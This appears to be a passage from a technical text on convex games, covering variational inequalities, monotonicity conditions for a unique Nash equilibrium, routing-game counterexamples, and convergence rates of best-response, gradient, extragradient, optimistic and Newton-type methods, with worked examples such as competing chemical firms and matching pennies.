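For the two chemical firms, F(x) = (2x₁ + x₂ − 12, x₁ + 2x₂ − 12). At the cartel's outputs (3, 3), F is (−3, −3), so each firm's cost falls if it produces a little more. At the equilibrium (4, 4), F is zero.

An equilibrium does not require F to be zero if a limit stops the players from moving. Suppose neither firm can make more than 3. Both then make 3 in equilibrium, although F is still (−3, −3). A variational inequality covers both cases. Let X be the set of all joint actions. A joint action x* in X solves the variational inequality if

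F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y in X

No feasible move from x* has a negative inner product with F(x*). The capped firms can only reduce output, and a negative slope times a negative change is positive.

In a convex game with closed action sets and costs that are continuously differentiable in the player's own action, x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it solves the variational inequality. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) starts from this equivalence.

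To prove it, suppose first that x* is an equilibrium. Since Xᵢ is convex, player i can move a small fraction of the way from xᵢ* towards any other action yᵢ. This cannot lower its cost, so the slope in that direction, ∇ᵢfᵢ(x*)·(yᵢ − xᵢ*), is at least 0. Adding these slopes over all players gives the variational inequality.

Now suppose that x* solves the variational inequality, and let y differ from x* only in player i's action. The other players' terms are zero, so ∇ᵢfᵢ(x*)·(yᵢ − xᵢ*) ≥ 0. A convex cost lies on or above its tangent, so

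fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ fᵢ(x*) + ∇ᵢfᵢ(x*)·(yᵢ − xᵢ*) ≥ fᵢ(x*)

and player i cannot gain by switching to yᵢ.

The first half of the proof uses only the convexity of the players' feasible sets, and the second half needs convex costs. Without convex costs, the solutions of the variational inequality are the first-order Nash equilibria, which in the pursuit game included the worst outcomes for player 1. The first half also assumes that each player's feasible set does not depend on the other players' choices. When players share a constraint, the solutions are still equilibria, called normalized equilibria, but the variational inequality can miss other equilibria.

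The tangent argument also shows that the exploitability of any joint action x is at most the largest value of F(x)·(x − y) over all y in X. For the firms at (3, 3), with outputs between 0 and 6, this bound is 18 and the true exploitability is 4.5. The bound can be loose, but it is zero if and only if x is an equilibrium, and with linear constraints, computing it takes only one linear program per player.

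### Conditions with multipliers

If inequalities gᵢⱼ(xᵢ) ≤ 0 describe player i's action set, with each gᵢⱼ convex and differentiable, we can turn the variational inequality into equations. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which attach a multiplier λᵢⱼ to each constraint:

∇ᵢfᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼ∇gᵢⱼ(xᵢ*) = 0

λᵢⱼ ≥ 0, gᵢⱼ(xᵢ*) ≤ 0, λᵢⱼgᵢⱼ(xᵢ*) = 0

The last equation makes the multiplier zero for any constraint that does not bind. Linear equality constraints, such as flow conservation, add similar terms, but their multipliers can have either sign. For the capped firm 1, the constraint is x₁ − 3 ≤ 0 and the first condition is −3 + λ = 0. So λ = 3, the rate at which firm 1's profit would rise if its cap were raised while firm 2 stayed at 3.

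Because the costs and constraints are convex, any joint action that satisfies every player's first-order conditions is an equilibrium. Without a further assumption, an equilibrium may not satisfy these conditions. For example, if a player has cost x and the constraint x² ≤ 0, the only feasible action is 0, so it is optimal. But the cost has slope 1 there and the constraint has slope 0, so no multiplier can balance them. *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) rules out such cases by assuming a feasible point at which every nonlinear constraint holds strictly.

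### Monotone games and a short proof of uniqueness

A game is monotone if, for all joint actions x and y,

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0

It is strictly monotone if the left side is positive whenever x ≠ y, and strongly monotone if the left side is at least α|x − y|² for some fixed α > 0. With one player, F is the gradient of a single cost, and the three conditions mean that the cost is convex, strictly convex and strongly convex, respectively. With several players, every monotone game is convex, as we can see by letting x and y differ in only one player's action, but a convex game need not be monotone.

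A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. Each solves the variational inequality, so

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0

Adding the two gives (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which strict monotonicity allows only if x = y.

Strict monotonicity allows at most one equilibrium, and on compact action sets the existence theorem guarantees that there is one. On unbounded sets there may be none. For example, a single player with cost e⁻ˣ can always lower it by increasing x, even though the cost is strictly convex. Strong monotonicity guarantees exactly one equilibrium even on unbounded sets. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) draws the same distinction. Strict monotonicity also rules out mixed equilibria, because it makes each cost strictly convex in the player's own action, and it rules out further equilibria in which a coordinator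 correlates the players' choices.

A game that is monotone but not strictly monotone can have many equilibria, but they form a convex set. If x* is an equilibrium, monotonicity gives F(y)·(y − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y. Conversely, if F is continuous and F(y)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every y, letting y approach x* along the line from any point z shows that x* solves the variational inequality. The equilibria are therefore the points of X that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each y. A monotone game thus has no equilibrium, one, or infinitely many.

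Rosen's uniqueness theorem of 1965 is slightly more general, because it gives each player i a positive weight rᵢ. In terms of costs, his condition is

Σᵢ rᵢ(∇ᵢfᵢ(x) − ∇ᵢfᵢ(y))·(xᵢ − yᵢ) > 0 whenever x ≠ y

Rosen called the version of this condition for payoffs diagonal strict concavity. When all weights equal 1, the condition is strict monotonicity. The proof of uniqueness is the same, except that we multiply player i's inequalities by rᵢ before adding them. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive number does not change that player's best responses, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing units for each player's cost.

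The abstract of Rosen's paper states that the equilibrium is unique "for every strictly concave game". Strict concavity here is a joint condition on all players, and strict concavity of each payoff in the player's own action is not enough. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves the joint condition with all weights equal to 1, then uses Rosen's first two theorems to establish existence and uniqueness.

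### A test with second derivatives

Let J(x) be the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives. If h = x − y, then

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) = ∫₀¹ hᵀJ(y + th)h dt

Replacing J with its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, does not change hᵀJh. The game is therefore monotone if the symmetric part is positive semidefinite at every joint action, and strictly monotone if it is positive definite everywhere. If its eigenvalues are all at least some α > 0 everywhere, the game is strongly monotone. When the joint action set has an interior, the converse holds for monotone and strongly monotone games. It can fail for strictly monotone games, because a player with cost x⁴ has a strictly increasing slope but a second derivative of 0 at x = 0.

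The test for monotonicity uses the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the Jacobian J, which can differ in sign from those of J itself. Suppose both players choose from [−1, 1], with costs f₁ = ½x₁² + 3x₁x₂ and f₂ = ½x₂². The Jacobian has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), so both of its eigenvalues are 1. Its symmetric part has 1 on the diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 2.5 and −0.5. The game is therefore not monotone, but its equilibrium is unique because player 2 always chooses 0. Rosen's condition, which allows the players' costs to be weighted, does hold here. If we multiply player 2's cost by 9, the diagonal entries of the symmetric part become 1 and 9 and its determinant is 9 − 1.5² = 6.75, so it is positive definite.

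For two players whose Jacobian has rows (1, a) and (b, 1), suitable weights exist exactly when ab < 1. One player may therefore depend strongly on the other if the reverse dependence is weak enough.

The test can be difficult to carry out in larger games because the condition must hold at every joint action. In *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether a game with polynomial payoffs is monotone is strongly NP-hard, even when the payoffs have degree 3 in a player's own action. As a practical alternative, they propose a sequence of semidefinite programs that search for a sum-of-squares certificate of monotonicity, like the convexity certificate described earlier. For almost all monotone games, some program in the sequence finds one. A single semidefinite program can also compute the closest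 game to a given one that has a certificate of a chosen degree.

### The same curvature with one equilibrium or three

Let two players choose x₁ and x₂ from [0, 1], with costs

fᵢ = ½xᵢ² + a·x₁x₂ − xᵢ

Each player's cost has second derivative 1 in their own action for every a, so each player's problem is strongly convex and has a unique best response. Player 1's best response is 1 − a·x₂, cut off at 0 and 1. The Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and a elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 + a in the direction (1, 1), where both players move together, and 1 − a in the direction (1, −1), where they move in opposite directions.

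| a | 1 + a | 1 − a | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 3 | (1, 1) |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | every pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | (1/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

At a = 1/2 the game is strongly monotone and has one equilibrium. At a = 2 the eigenvalue 1 − a is negative, and two more equilibria appear at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). If player 2 chooses 0, player 1's best response is 1. If player 1 chooses 1, player 2 would like to choose 1 − 2 = −1 but is constrained to 0. So (1, 0) is an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is (0, 1). Monotonicity fails between these corners: F is (0, 1) at x = (1, 0) and (1, 0) at y = (0, 1), so (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) = (−1, 1)·(1, −1) = −2. Weighting the players does not restore it, because the product of the two interactions is 4, while the product of the players' own curvatures is 1. Strong convexity in each player's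 own action is therefore not enough for uniqueness. In this game, each player's own curvature must also outweigh the interaction.

A market with economies of scale gives costs of this kind. Suppose the price is 4 − 2(x₁ + x₂) and a firm that makes x units spends 3x − 1.5x², so each additional unit is cheaper to make. Firm 1's profit is x₁ − ½x₁² − 2x₁x₂, which gives the game with a = 2. At (1, 0) firm 1 has the whole market and earns 1/2, while at (1/3, 1/3) each firm earns 1/18. Both firms have the same costs, so the costs don't determine which firm gets the market.

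Kolstad and Mathiesen, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Uniqueness of a Cournot Equilibrium*, give an exact criterion for competition of this type, in which firms sell the same good and choose quantities. Under some regularity conditions, the equilibrium is unique if and only if the Jacobian, restricted to the firms that produce a positive amount, has a positive determinant at every equilibrium. With a = 2, the determinant at (1/3, 1/3) is 1 − a² = −3, so there must be other equilibria. With a = 1/2, it is 3/4, and the equilibrium is unique.

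At a = 1 the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026) use a similar game in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, in which each player chooses any real number and player i has cost ½xᵢ² + x₁x₂. Every pair with x₁ + x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. This game belongs to the class they study, and they note that games in that class can also have no equilibrium. The linear quadratic game without an equilibrium is also in the class, because its Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues 8 and 0.

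### Uniqueness without monotonicity

A game can fail the test and still have a unique equilibrium, as the case a = −2 shows. Each player wants to do more when the other does more, but the best response is 1 whatever the other chooses.

The equilibrium is also unique under a weaker condition than the proof uses. Each player's part of the variational inequality holds separately, so if x and y are both equilibria, (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y))·(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0 for *every* player i. A second equilibrium is therefore impossible if, for any two different joint actions, this product is positive for at least one player, even if the sum over players is negative. Parise and Ozdaglar use conditions of this kind. If each player chooses a single number from an interval and the Jacobian is constant, the equilibrium is unique whenever all principal minors of the Jacobian are positive. These are the determinants of the matrix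 and of every smaller matrix obtained by deleting the same rows and columns.

Suppose three players sit in a ring, and each has cost ½xᵢ² + 3xᵢxᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ on [0, 1], where player 3's neighbour is player 1. The symmetric part of the Jacobian of the marginal costs has smallest eigenvalue −1/2, and no weights on the players make it positive definite. But the principal minors of the Jacobian itself are all positive (1, 1 and 28 for orders 1, 2 and 3), so (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is the only equilibrium. With two players and the same costs, there are three equilibria, because a high x₁ leads to a low x₂, which leads back to a high x₁. In the ring of three, a high x₁ leads to a low x₃, then a high x₂, and then a low x₁, which reverses the original deviation.

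Parise and Ozdaglar extend the quadratic family to many players on a network. Player i minimises ½xᵢ² + K·xᵢzᵢ − aᵢxᵢ, where zᵢ is the sum of its neighbours' actions and actions are nonnegative. The Jacobian is I + KG, where G is the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours. For K > 0, a game on a symmetric network is strongly monotone when K times the most negative eigenvalue of G is above −1. If everyone is connected to everyone, that eigenvalue is −1, so the game is strongly monotone for K below 1, however many players there are. In a star with one centre and four other players, the eigenvalue is −2 and K must be below 1/2, so adding links can make a game strongly monotone.

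Failing the Jacobian test at the edge of the action sets may also be harmless. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan study bidders who each pay their bid and receive a share of a resource in proportion to it. With two bidders, player 1's cost is b₁ − b₁/(b₁ + b₂), and the only equilibrium is for both to bid 1/4. They prove that no weights make the symmetric part positive definite at all nonnegative bids. With equal weights, however, the off-diagonal entries cancel, and the diagonal entries are 2b₂/(b₁ + b₂)³ and 2b₁/(b₁ + b₂)³, so the game is strictly monotone when both bids are positive. No equilibrium has a zero bid, because if one player bids 0, the other wins the whole resource with any positive bid and always prefers a smaller one. For this and similar games, they propose a generalised version of Rosen's condition, which can compare each player's share of the total bids instead of the bids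 themselves.

### Zero-sum games and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's cost is φ(x₁, x₂) and player 2's is −φ(x₁, x₂). The game is convex if φ is convex in x₁ and concave in x₂. The off-diagonal blocks of the Jacobian are negative transposes of each other, so they cancel in the symmetric part. The diagonal blocks are the second derivatives of each player's cost in that player's own variables. These are positive semidefinite by convexity, so every such game is monotone. In matching pennies, the symmetric part is the zero matrix, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone, even though its equilibrium is unique.

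The equilibrium stays unique under opposed interactions when the players also have private costs. If we change the sign of the interaction for player 2 only, so that f₂ = ½x₂² − a·x₁x₂ − x₂, the symmetric part of the game's Jacobian becomes the identity matrix, so the game is strongly monotone for every a.

The argument fails with three players. We can turn any two-player game into a zero-sum game by adding a third player who has only one action and whose cost is −f₁ − f₂. Doing this to the game with a = 2 preserves all three of its equilibria.

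In a potential game, F is the gradient of the potential function Φ. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) recalls that a differentiable F is the gradient of a single function if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric. The quadratic family is therefore a potential game for every a, with

Φ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² + a·x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂

A potential game is monotone exactly when Φ is convex, and at a = 2 Φ is not convex. It has minima at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it equals −1/2, and a saddle point at (1/3, 1/3), where it equals −1/3. From the saddle, neither player can lower Φ by moving alone, but the two could lower it together by moving in opposite directions. Matching pennies is monotone but has no potential, because its Jacobian is not symmetric.

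### Several equilibria in routing games

For a player who splits its flow over a network, the entry of F for each link is the modified cost from the routing section, which includes the delay the player causes itself. With very many small drivers, the equilibrium link times are unique. It was long unclear whether this also holds for large players who share the same link times. Earlier work proved uniqueness when all players have the same origin, destination and demand, or when the link times are polynomials of degree at most 3.

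Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues (2009), in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, found the first counterexamples. In one, two players send traffic from s to t in a network with four nodes, s, u, v and t. Player 1 sends about 1,425 units and player 2 about 285. The traffic can go directly, through u, through v, or through v and then u.

| Flow on each route | s–u–t | s–v–t | s–v–u–t | Direct |
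|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first equilibrium | 500 | 500 | 0 | 425.4 |
| Player 1, second equilibrium | 504 | 504 | 0 | 417.4 |
| Player 2, first equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 100 | 185.4 |
| Player 2, second equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 95 | 190.4 |

The flows are almost the same in the two equilibria, but the slopes of the link times are very different. Travel times rise more steeply above about 599 units of flow on the links from s to v and from u to t, and above 609.5 on the direct link. The flows on all three links are just above these thresholds in the first equilibrium and just below them in the second. The delay that player 1's own traffic adds is nearly 190 lower in the second equilibrium on each of its three routes, so the routes remain equally attractive to it. Both players also have slightly lower costs there.

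Bhaskar and colleagues also determined which networks have a unique equilibrium for all link times that never fall with traffic and for which zℓ(z) is strictly convex. For two players, who may have different origins and destinations, these are the generalized series-parallel networks. We can build any such network from a single link by repeatedly doubling a link, placing a new node on a link, or attaching a new node by one link. The four-node network above is the smallest exception, because it links every pair of nodes.

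With more players, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on the number of player types, where players of the same type have the same origin, destination and demand. For two types that share an origin and a destination, the equilibrium is unique on networks built by doubling and dividing links between those two nodes. For three or more types, the network must essentially consist of bundles of parallel paths joined at single nodes. Otherwise several equilibria are possible, as in an example with five links, 200 players and three types.

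The proof compares two supposed equilibria. Suppose that, around some loop, a player's flow changes in the same direction as the total flow. On the links where the player's flow has risen, the total has not fallen, so the modified cost is higher in the second equilibrium, and by the same reasoning it is lower on the links where the player's flow has fallen. The player could then lower its cost by moving traffic back, so the second joint action is not an equilibrium. Such a loop always exists on the networks listed above. In the counterexamples, whenever one player shifts flow around a loop, the total changes in the opposite direction on at least one of its links.

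Bhaskar and Lolakapuri later constructed a four-player network with exactly three equilibria, two with rational flows and one with irrational flows. They used the two rational equilibria to represent a yes-or-no choice in their proof that equilibria can be hard to compute.

Instead of restricting the network, we can restrict the link times. Harks, in the paper on Frank–Wolfe dynamics, determines exactly which restriction is needed with n players. On one link with total flow z, and for changes u₁, …, uₙ in the players' flows, the Jacobian gives

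uᵀJu = ℓ′(z)[Σuᵢ² + (Σuᵢ)²] + ℓ″(z)(Σxᵢuᵢ)(Σuᵢ)

Only the last term can be negative if ℓ is convex and increasing. In the worst case, one player has all the traffic on the link and withdraws one unit while each of the others adds 2/(n − 1). The expression then equals (2 + 4/(n − 1))ℓ′(z) − zℓ″(z). The large player now has less traffic on the link, but the steeper slope of ℓ raises its modified cost, which gives it a reason to withdraw even more.

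The resulting condition is

zℓ″(z) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1))ℓ′(z)

together with the requirement that ℓ(z) + zℓ′(z) is strictly increasing. If all link times satisfy both, the game is strictly monotone and the equilibrium is unique on every network. If a class of link times violates either one, and the class allows adding constants and multiplying by positive numbers, some network with link times from that class has several equilibria.

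For ℓ(z) = zᵈ the condition is d − 1 ≤ 2 + 4/(n − 1). Degrees up to 3 satisfy it for any number of players, which agrees with the earlier result. The BPR formula has degree 4, so the condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for up to five players. With six or more players, some networks with BPR link times have several equilibria, but many still have only one, including any network of parallel links.

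## Computing an equilibrium

Even when a game has exactly one equilibrium, its players may never reach it. If the two chemical firms keep choosing their best output given the other's last output, they settle at the equilibrium, but three such firms can switch between extremes forever. Whether a method converges depends mostly on how strongly the players' choices affect one another, and for some convex games nobody knows a fast method.

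### Repeated best response

In the simplest method, every player repeatedly switches to its best response to the others' latest actions:

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = the action yᵢ in Xᵢ that minimises fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢᵗ)

Here xᵗ is the joint action in round t. Each player solves one convex program per round. Both chemical firms start at an output of 0 and then produce 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, so their distance from the equilibrium output of 4 halves each round.

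With a third firm that has the same costs, the price is 12 minus the total output of all three. A firm's best response is 6 minus half of its rivals' total output, and in equilibrium each firm produces 3. If all three start at 0, they all jump to 6. Each firm's rivals then produce 12 in total, so each firm drops to 0, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose player i's cost has curvature at least μᵢ in its own action, and a change of size 1 in player j's action changes the slope of player i's cost by at most Lᵢⱼ. Then the same change moves player i's best response by at most Lᵢⱼ/μᵢ. If, for every player i, the sum of these ratios over the other players is at most q < 1, each round multiplies the largest error among the players by at most q. The sum is 1/2 with two firms and 1 with three, so the condition fails with three.

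The game with three firms is strongly monotone, since its Jacobian has the eigenvalues 1, 1 and 4, so strong monotonicity does not guarantee that this method converges. The method does converge if the firms take turns. They produce 6, 3 and 1.5 in the first round and 3.75, 3.375 and about 2.44 in the second. Their outputs converge to 3 because each move lowers the same convex potential function. The method also converges if all firms move at once but go only halfway to their best responses, which shrinks the distance from the equilibrium by at least a quarter per round. Neither change helps in matching pennies, where the best response to anything but an even mix is always heads or always tails.

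### Simultaneous gradient steps

Players can also take small steps, which spares them the convex programs. Each player moves against the slope of its own cost and then returns to the nearest point of its action set:

xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ − hF(xᵗ))

An equilibrium x* satisfies the variational inequality, which is equivalent to x* = P(x* − hF(x*)), where F is the pseudo-gradient, h > 0 is the step size, and P maps each player's action to the nearest allowed one. Players who reach x* therefore stay there.

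Suppose the game is strongly monotone with constant α, and F is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so

|xᵗ⁺¹ − x*|² ≤ |xᵗ − x* − h(F(xᵗ) − F(x*))|² ≤ (1 − 2hα + h²L²)|xᵗ − x*|²

The distance shrinks by a constant factor per round whenever h < 2α/L². At the best step size for this bound, h = α/L², the factor is √(1 − α²/L²), so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with (L/α)².

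For the three firms, α = 1 and L = 4, so the bound guarantees convergence for h below 1/8. Any h below 1/2 works, because the game's Jacobian is symmetric. A gradient step with h = 1/2 is a best response in this game, which explains the cycle. With h = 2/5, the distance shrinks by at least 40% per round.

### Why monotonicity is not enough

Let two players choose x₁ and x₂ from [−1, 1], with costs

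f₁ = x₁x₂ and f₂ = −x₁x₂

This is matching pennies in rescaled variables, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). The pseudo-gradient is F(x) = (x₂, −x₁), and (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is zero for all x and y, so the game is monotone. A gradient step inside the bounds leads from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − hx₂, x₂ + hx₁). The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x₁ − hx₂)² + (x₂ + hx₁)² = (1 + h²)(x₁² + x₂²)

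So every round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1 the distance grows by only about 0.5% per round, but players who start at distance 0.1 reach distance 1 after 463 rounds. The bounds then stop the growth, and the players keep circling at a distance of about 1. Their exploitability, |x₁| + |x₂| in this game, stays at roughly 1 or more.

F is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so every straight step along F that stays inside the bounds takes the players farther from the equilibrium. A smaller step slows the spiral but cannot reverse it, and no schedule of step sizes leads to the equilibrium unless the players start there.

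Some monotone games exclude such rotation. A game is co-coercive if, for some λ > 0,

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ λ|F(x) − F(y)|²

In such a game, gradient steps with h < 2λ never increase the distance from any equilibrium, and they reduce it until F(x) equals its equilibrium value. Every potential game with a smooth convex potential satisfies the inequality, including the quadratic game with a = 1 from the previous section. The spiralling game does not, because the left side is always zero and the right side is not.

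### Extragradient and optimistic steps

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step first and then uses the slopes found there to move from the original point:

yᵗ = P(xᵗ − hF(xᵗ))

xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ − hF(yᵗ))

In the spiralling game, the trial point is (x₁ − hx₂, x₂ + hx₁) and the new point is

((1 − h²)x₁ − hx₂, (1 − h²)x₂ + hx₁)

With step size h, each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − h²)² + h², and therefore the distance by √(1 − h² + h⁴). This factor is below 1 whenever 0 < h < 1. At the best step size, h = 1/√2, it is about 0.87, and 33 rounds reduce the distance a hundredfold.

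The method converges in every monotone game that has an equilibrium, provided that F is Lipschitz and h < 1/L, because

|xᵗ⁺¹ − x*|² ≤ |xᵗ − x*|² − (1 − h²L²)|xᵗ − yᵗ|²

Each round therefore brings the players closer to every equilibrium until the trial step no longer moves them.

Extragradient is awkward as a description of how players learn, because it requires slopes at a joint action that nobody has played. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, study the optimistic gradient method, which uses the previous round's slopes in place of a trial step:

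xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ − 2hF(xᵗ) + hF(xᵗ⁻¹)

Each player forecasts its next slope by adding the latest change in slope to the current one, and follows that forecast. In the spiralling game with h < 1/2, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in the long run by the factor √((1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2) per round. At h = 0.1 this factor is about 0.995, the same as for extragradient, but this method evaluates the slopes once per round and extragradient evaluates them twice.

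### How fast the players converge

The *last iterate* is the joint action the players reach after T rounds, not the average over all rounds. In strongly monotone games, its error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Extragradient and optimistic steps need a number of rounds proportional to L/α, according to rates listed by Golowich and colleagues, whereas the bound for plain gradient steps is proportional to (L/α)². Strictly monotone games have weaker guarantees. Leon and colleagues note that learning can reach the unique equilibrium of such a game, but the method Golowich and colleagues discuss for this class needs shrinking steps and comes without a convergence rate.

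For monotone games without constraints, Golowich and colleagues prove that optimistic steps satisfy

|F(x^T)| ≤ 60D/(h√T)

where D bounds the initial distance from the equilibrium. The theorem requires h ≤ 1/(150L), and an even smaller step if the Jacobian varies quickly. Exploitability, measured over a bounded set of deviations, also falls as 1/√T. The constants are very cautious. In the spiralling game, |F| equals the distance from the equilibrium, and the bound drops below D only after 81 million rounds. In fact, the distance halves about every 31,000 rounds at the largest step the theorem allows, and larger steps are much faster.

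Yet the rate 1/√T is the best possible for this kind of method over all monotone games. For example, if the costs are σx₁x₂ and −σx₁x₂ with a small σ, extragradient multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(1 − h²σ² + h⁴σ⁴) per round. With σ = 1/(h√T), about 61% of the initial distance D remains after T rounds, and |F|, which is σ times the distance, is about 0.61D/(h√T). The error shrinks by a constant factor per round for any fixed σ, but for every T there is a σ small enough that the players are still far from equilibrium after T rounds.

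The average of the trial points does better. Inside the bounds, each extragradient round moves the players by −hF(yᵗ), so the F(yᵗ) over T rounds sum to (x⁰ − x^T)/h. Since F is linear in this game, F at the average trial point has length at most 2D/(hT), whatever σ is. In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) cite earlier work that proves the 1/T rate for averages in general, but they argue that the last iterate still matters because an average can converge while the players circle forever.

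Their own result extends the 1/√T rate for the last iterate to arbitrary convex constraints. One difficulty was measuring progress, because F need not be zero at a constrained equilibrium, as with the two chemical firms whose output was capped at 3. Cai and colleagues use the tangent residual, the length of the part of −F that the players can still follow without leaving their sets, which is zero at the capped firms' equilibrium. It never increases between extragradient steps, while other common measures, including exploitability, can rise temporarily. Their first proof relied on an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, which they found with a sum-of-squares program and later simplified.

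Faster methods exist if only the solution matters. *Extragradient Method* (2021) proves that |F|² falls as 1/T for extragradient. It contrasts this with accelerated methods, which reach 1/T², the optimal rate for monotone games with a Lipschitz F. These methods add a pull towards the starting point that weakens over time.

Noise slows convergence. Chandak and colleagues study plain gradient steps in co-coercive games when each player sees the slope of its cost plus a random error, whose variance may grow with the size of the actions. Earlier results on the last iterate had assumed that the noise vanishes near an equilibrium. With steps that shrink as t^(−2/3), the players converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1. *Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) covers all monotone games with compact action sets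 and improves on the earlier rate of t^(−1/5), without requiring players to fix the number of rounds in advance. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) treats players who see only their own realised costs, in two-player zero-sum games with multilinear costs on convex sets.

| Game | What the players see | Method | Error of the last iterate after t rounds |
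|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Exact slopes | Any of the three gradient methods | Shrinks by a constant factor per round |
| Strongly monotone | Noisy slopes | Gradient steps | Mean squared error of order 1/t |
| Co-coercive | Exact slopes | Gradient steps | Exploitability of order 1/√t |
| Co-coercive | Noisy slopes | Gradient steps | Mean of \|F\|² of order log(t)/t^(1/3) |
| Monotone | Exact slopes | Extragradient or optimistic steps | Exploitability of order 1/√t |
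| Monotone, compact sets | Noisy slopes | Modified gradient method | Order t^(−1/4) |
| Zero-sum, multilinear | Own costs only | Modified gradient method | Order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors |

With a rate of 1/√t, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. The ellipsoid method avoids this by repeatedly cutting away part of the search region, and its number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of digits. In a monotone game, F(y)·(y − x*) ≥ 0 for every joint action y and equilibrium x*, so evaluating F at y rules out every point x with F(y)·(x − y) > 0. These cuts are valid as long as some point x* satisfies the first inequality for all y, which is called the Minty condition. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) shows that this condition suffices for a fast algorithm even if the game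 is not monotone. However, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the condition holds approximately, even for two players with multilinear payoffs on polytopes.

### Solving the optimality conditions directly

A solver that knows every player's cost can also use second derivatives. Newton's method replaces F by its linear approximation at the current point and solves the resulting variational inequality. In each round, it finds the xᵗ⁺¹ in X for which

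[F(xᵗ) + J(xᵗ)(xᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ)]·(y − xᵗ⁺¹) ≥ 0 for every y in X

where J is the Jacobian of F. If all costs are quadratic, F is already linear, and one round finds an equilibrium. That includes the spiralling game, in which rotation does no harm because the solver never follows F step by step.

For other costs, Newton's method converges quadratically near an equilibrium where the symmetric part of J is positive definite and J changes smoothly, meaning that each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. In the previous section's example of two bidders competing for shares of a resource, if both bid b, Newton's method gives 2b − 4b² as the next bid for each. An error of e from the equilibrium bid of 1/4 becomes −4e². From a starting bid of 0.2, the next three bids are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936.

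Far from the equilibrium, the same formula can fail: from a bid of 0.6, it proposes −0.24, which is not a valid bid. Practical solvers therefore control the step. PATH, which Dirkse and Ferris introduced in 1995, works on the KKT conditions, including the multipliers. It solves each linearised problem by pivoting, much as the simplex method solves a linear program, and so traces a path from the current point to the Newton point. If the Newton point does not reduce the violation of the conditions enough, PATH searches along the path for a point that does.

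These solvers are very accurate when they succeed, but they are not guaranteed to succeed in general. They can stall at a point that violates the optimality conditions but where no small change reduces the violation. When a game has several equilibria, the starting point influences which one they find. In every round they must solve a linear system in all players' variables, and whoever runs them must know every player's cost function. The exploitability test from the section on existence can confirm any solution they return. The NashOpt library, discussed with shared constraints, also starts from the players' joint optimality conditions.

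### What no-regret learning guarantees

Learning theory asks less of each player. After T rounds, player i's cumulative regret is what it could have saved by playing one fixed action throughout:

Rᵢ(T) = Σₜ fᵢ(xᵗ) − min over yᵢ in Xᵢ of Σₜ fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢᵗ)

A method is no-regret if Rᵢ(T)/T tends to zero whatever the other players do. Gradient steps with sizes proportional to 1/√t achieve this on bounded sets, with regret of order √T, and so do optimistic steps. Extragradient does not, because an opponent can make the regret grow in proportion to T if the players use every other round for the trial step, as Golowich and colleagues point out.

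In a two-player zero-sum convex game, the players' average actions have an exploitability of at most (R₁(T) + R₂(T))/T. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because player 1's cost is convex in x₁ and concave in x₂. So if the players in the spiralling game take plain gradient steps with shrinking sizes, their average actions approach an equilibrium, although their actions keep circling.

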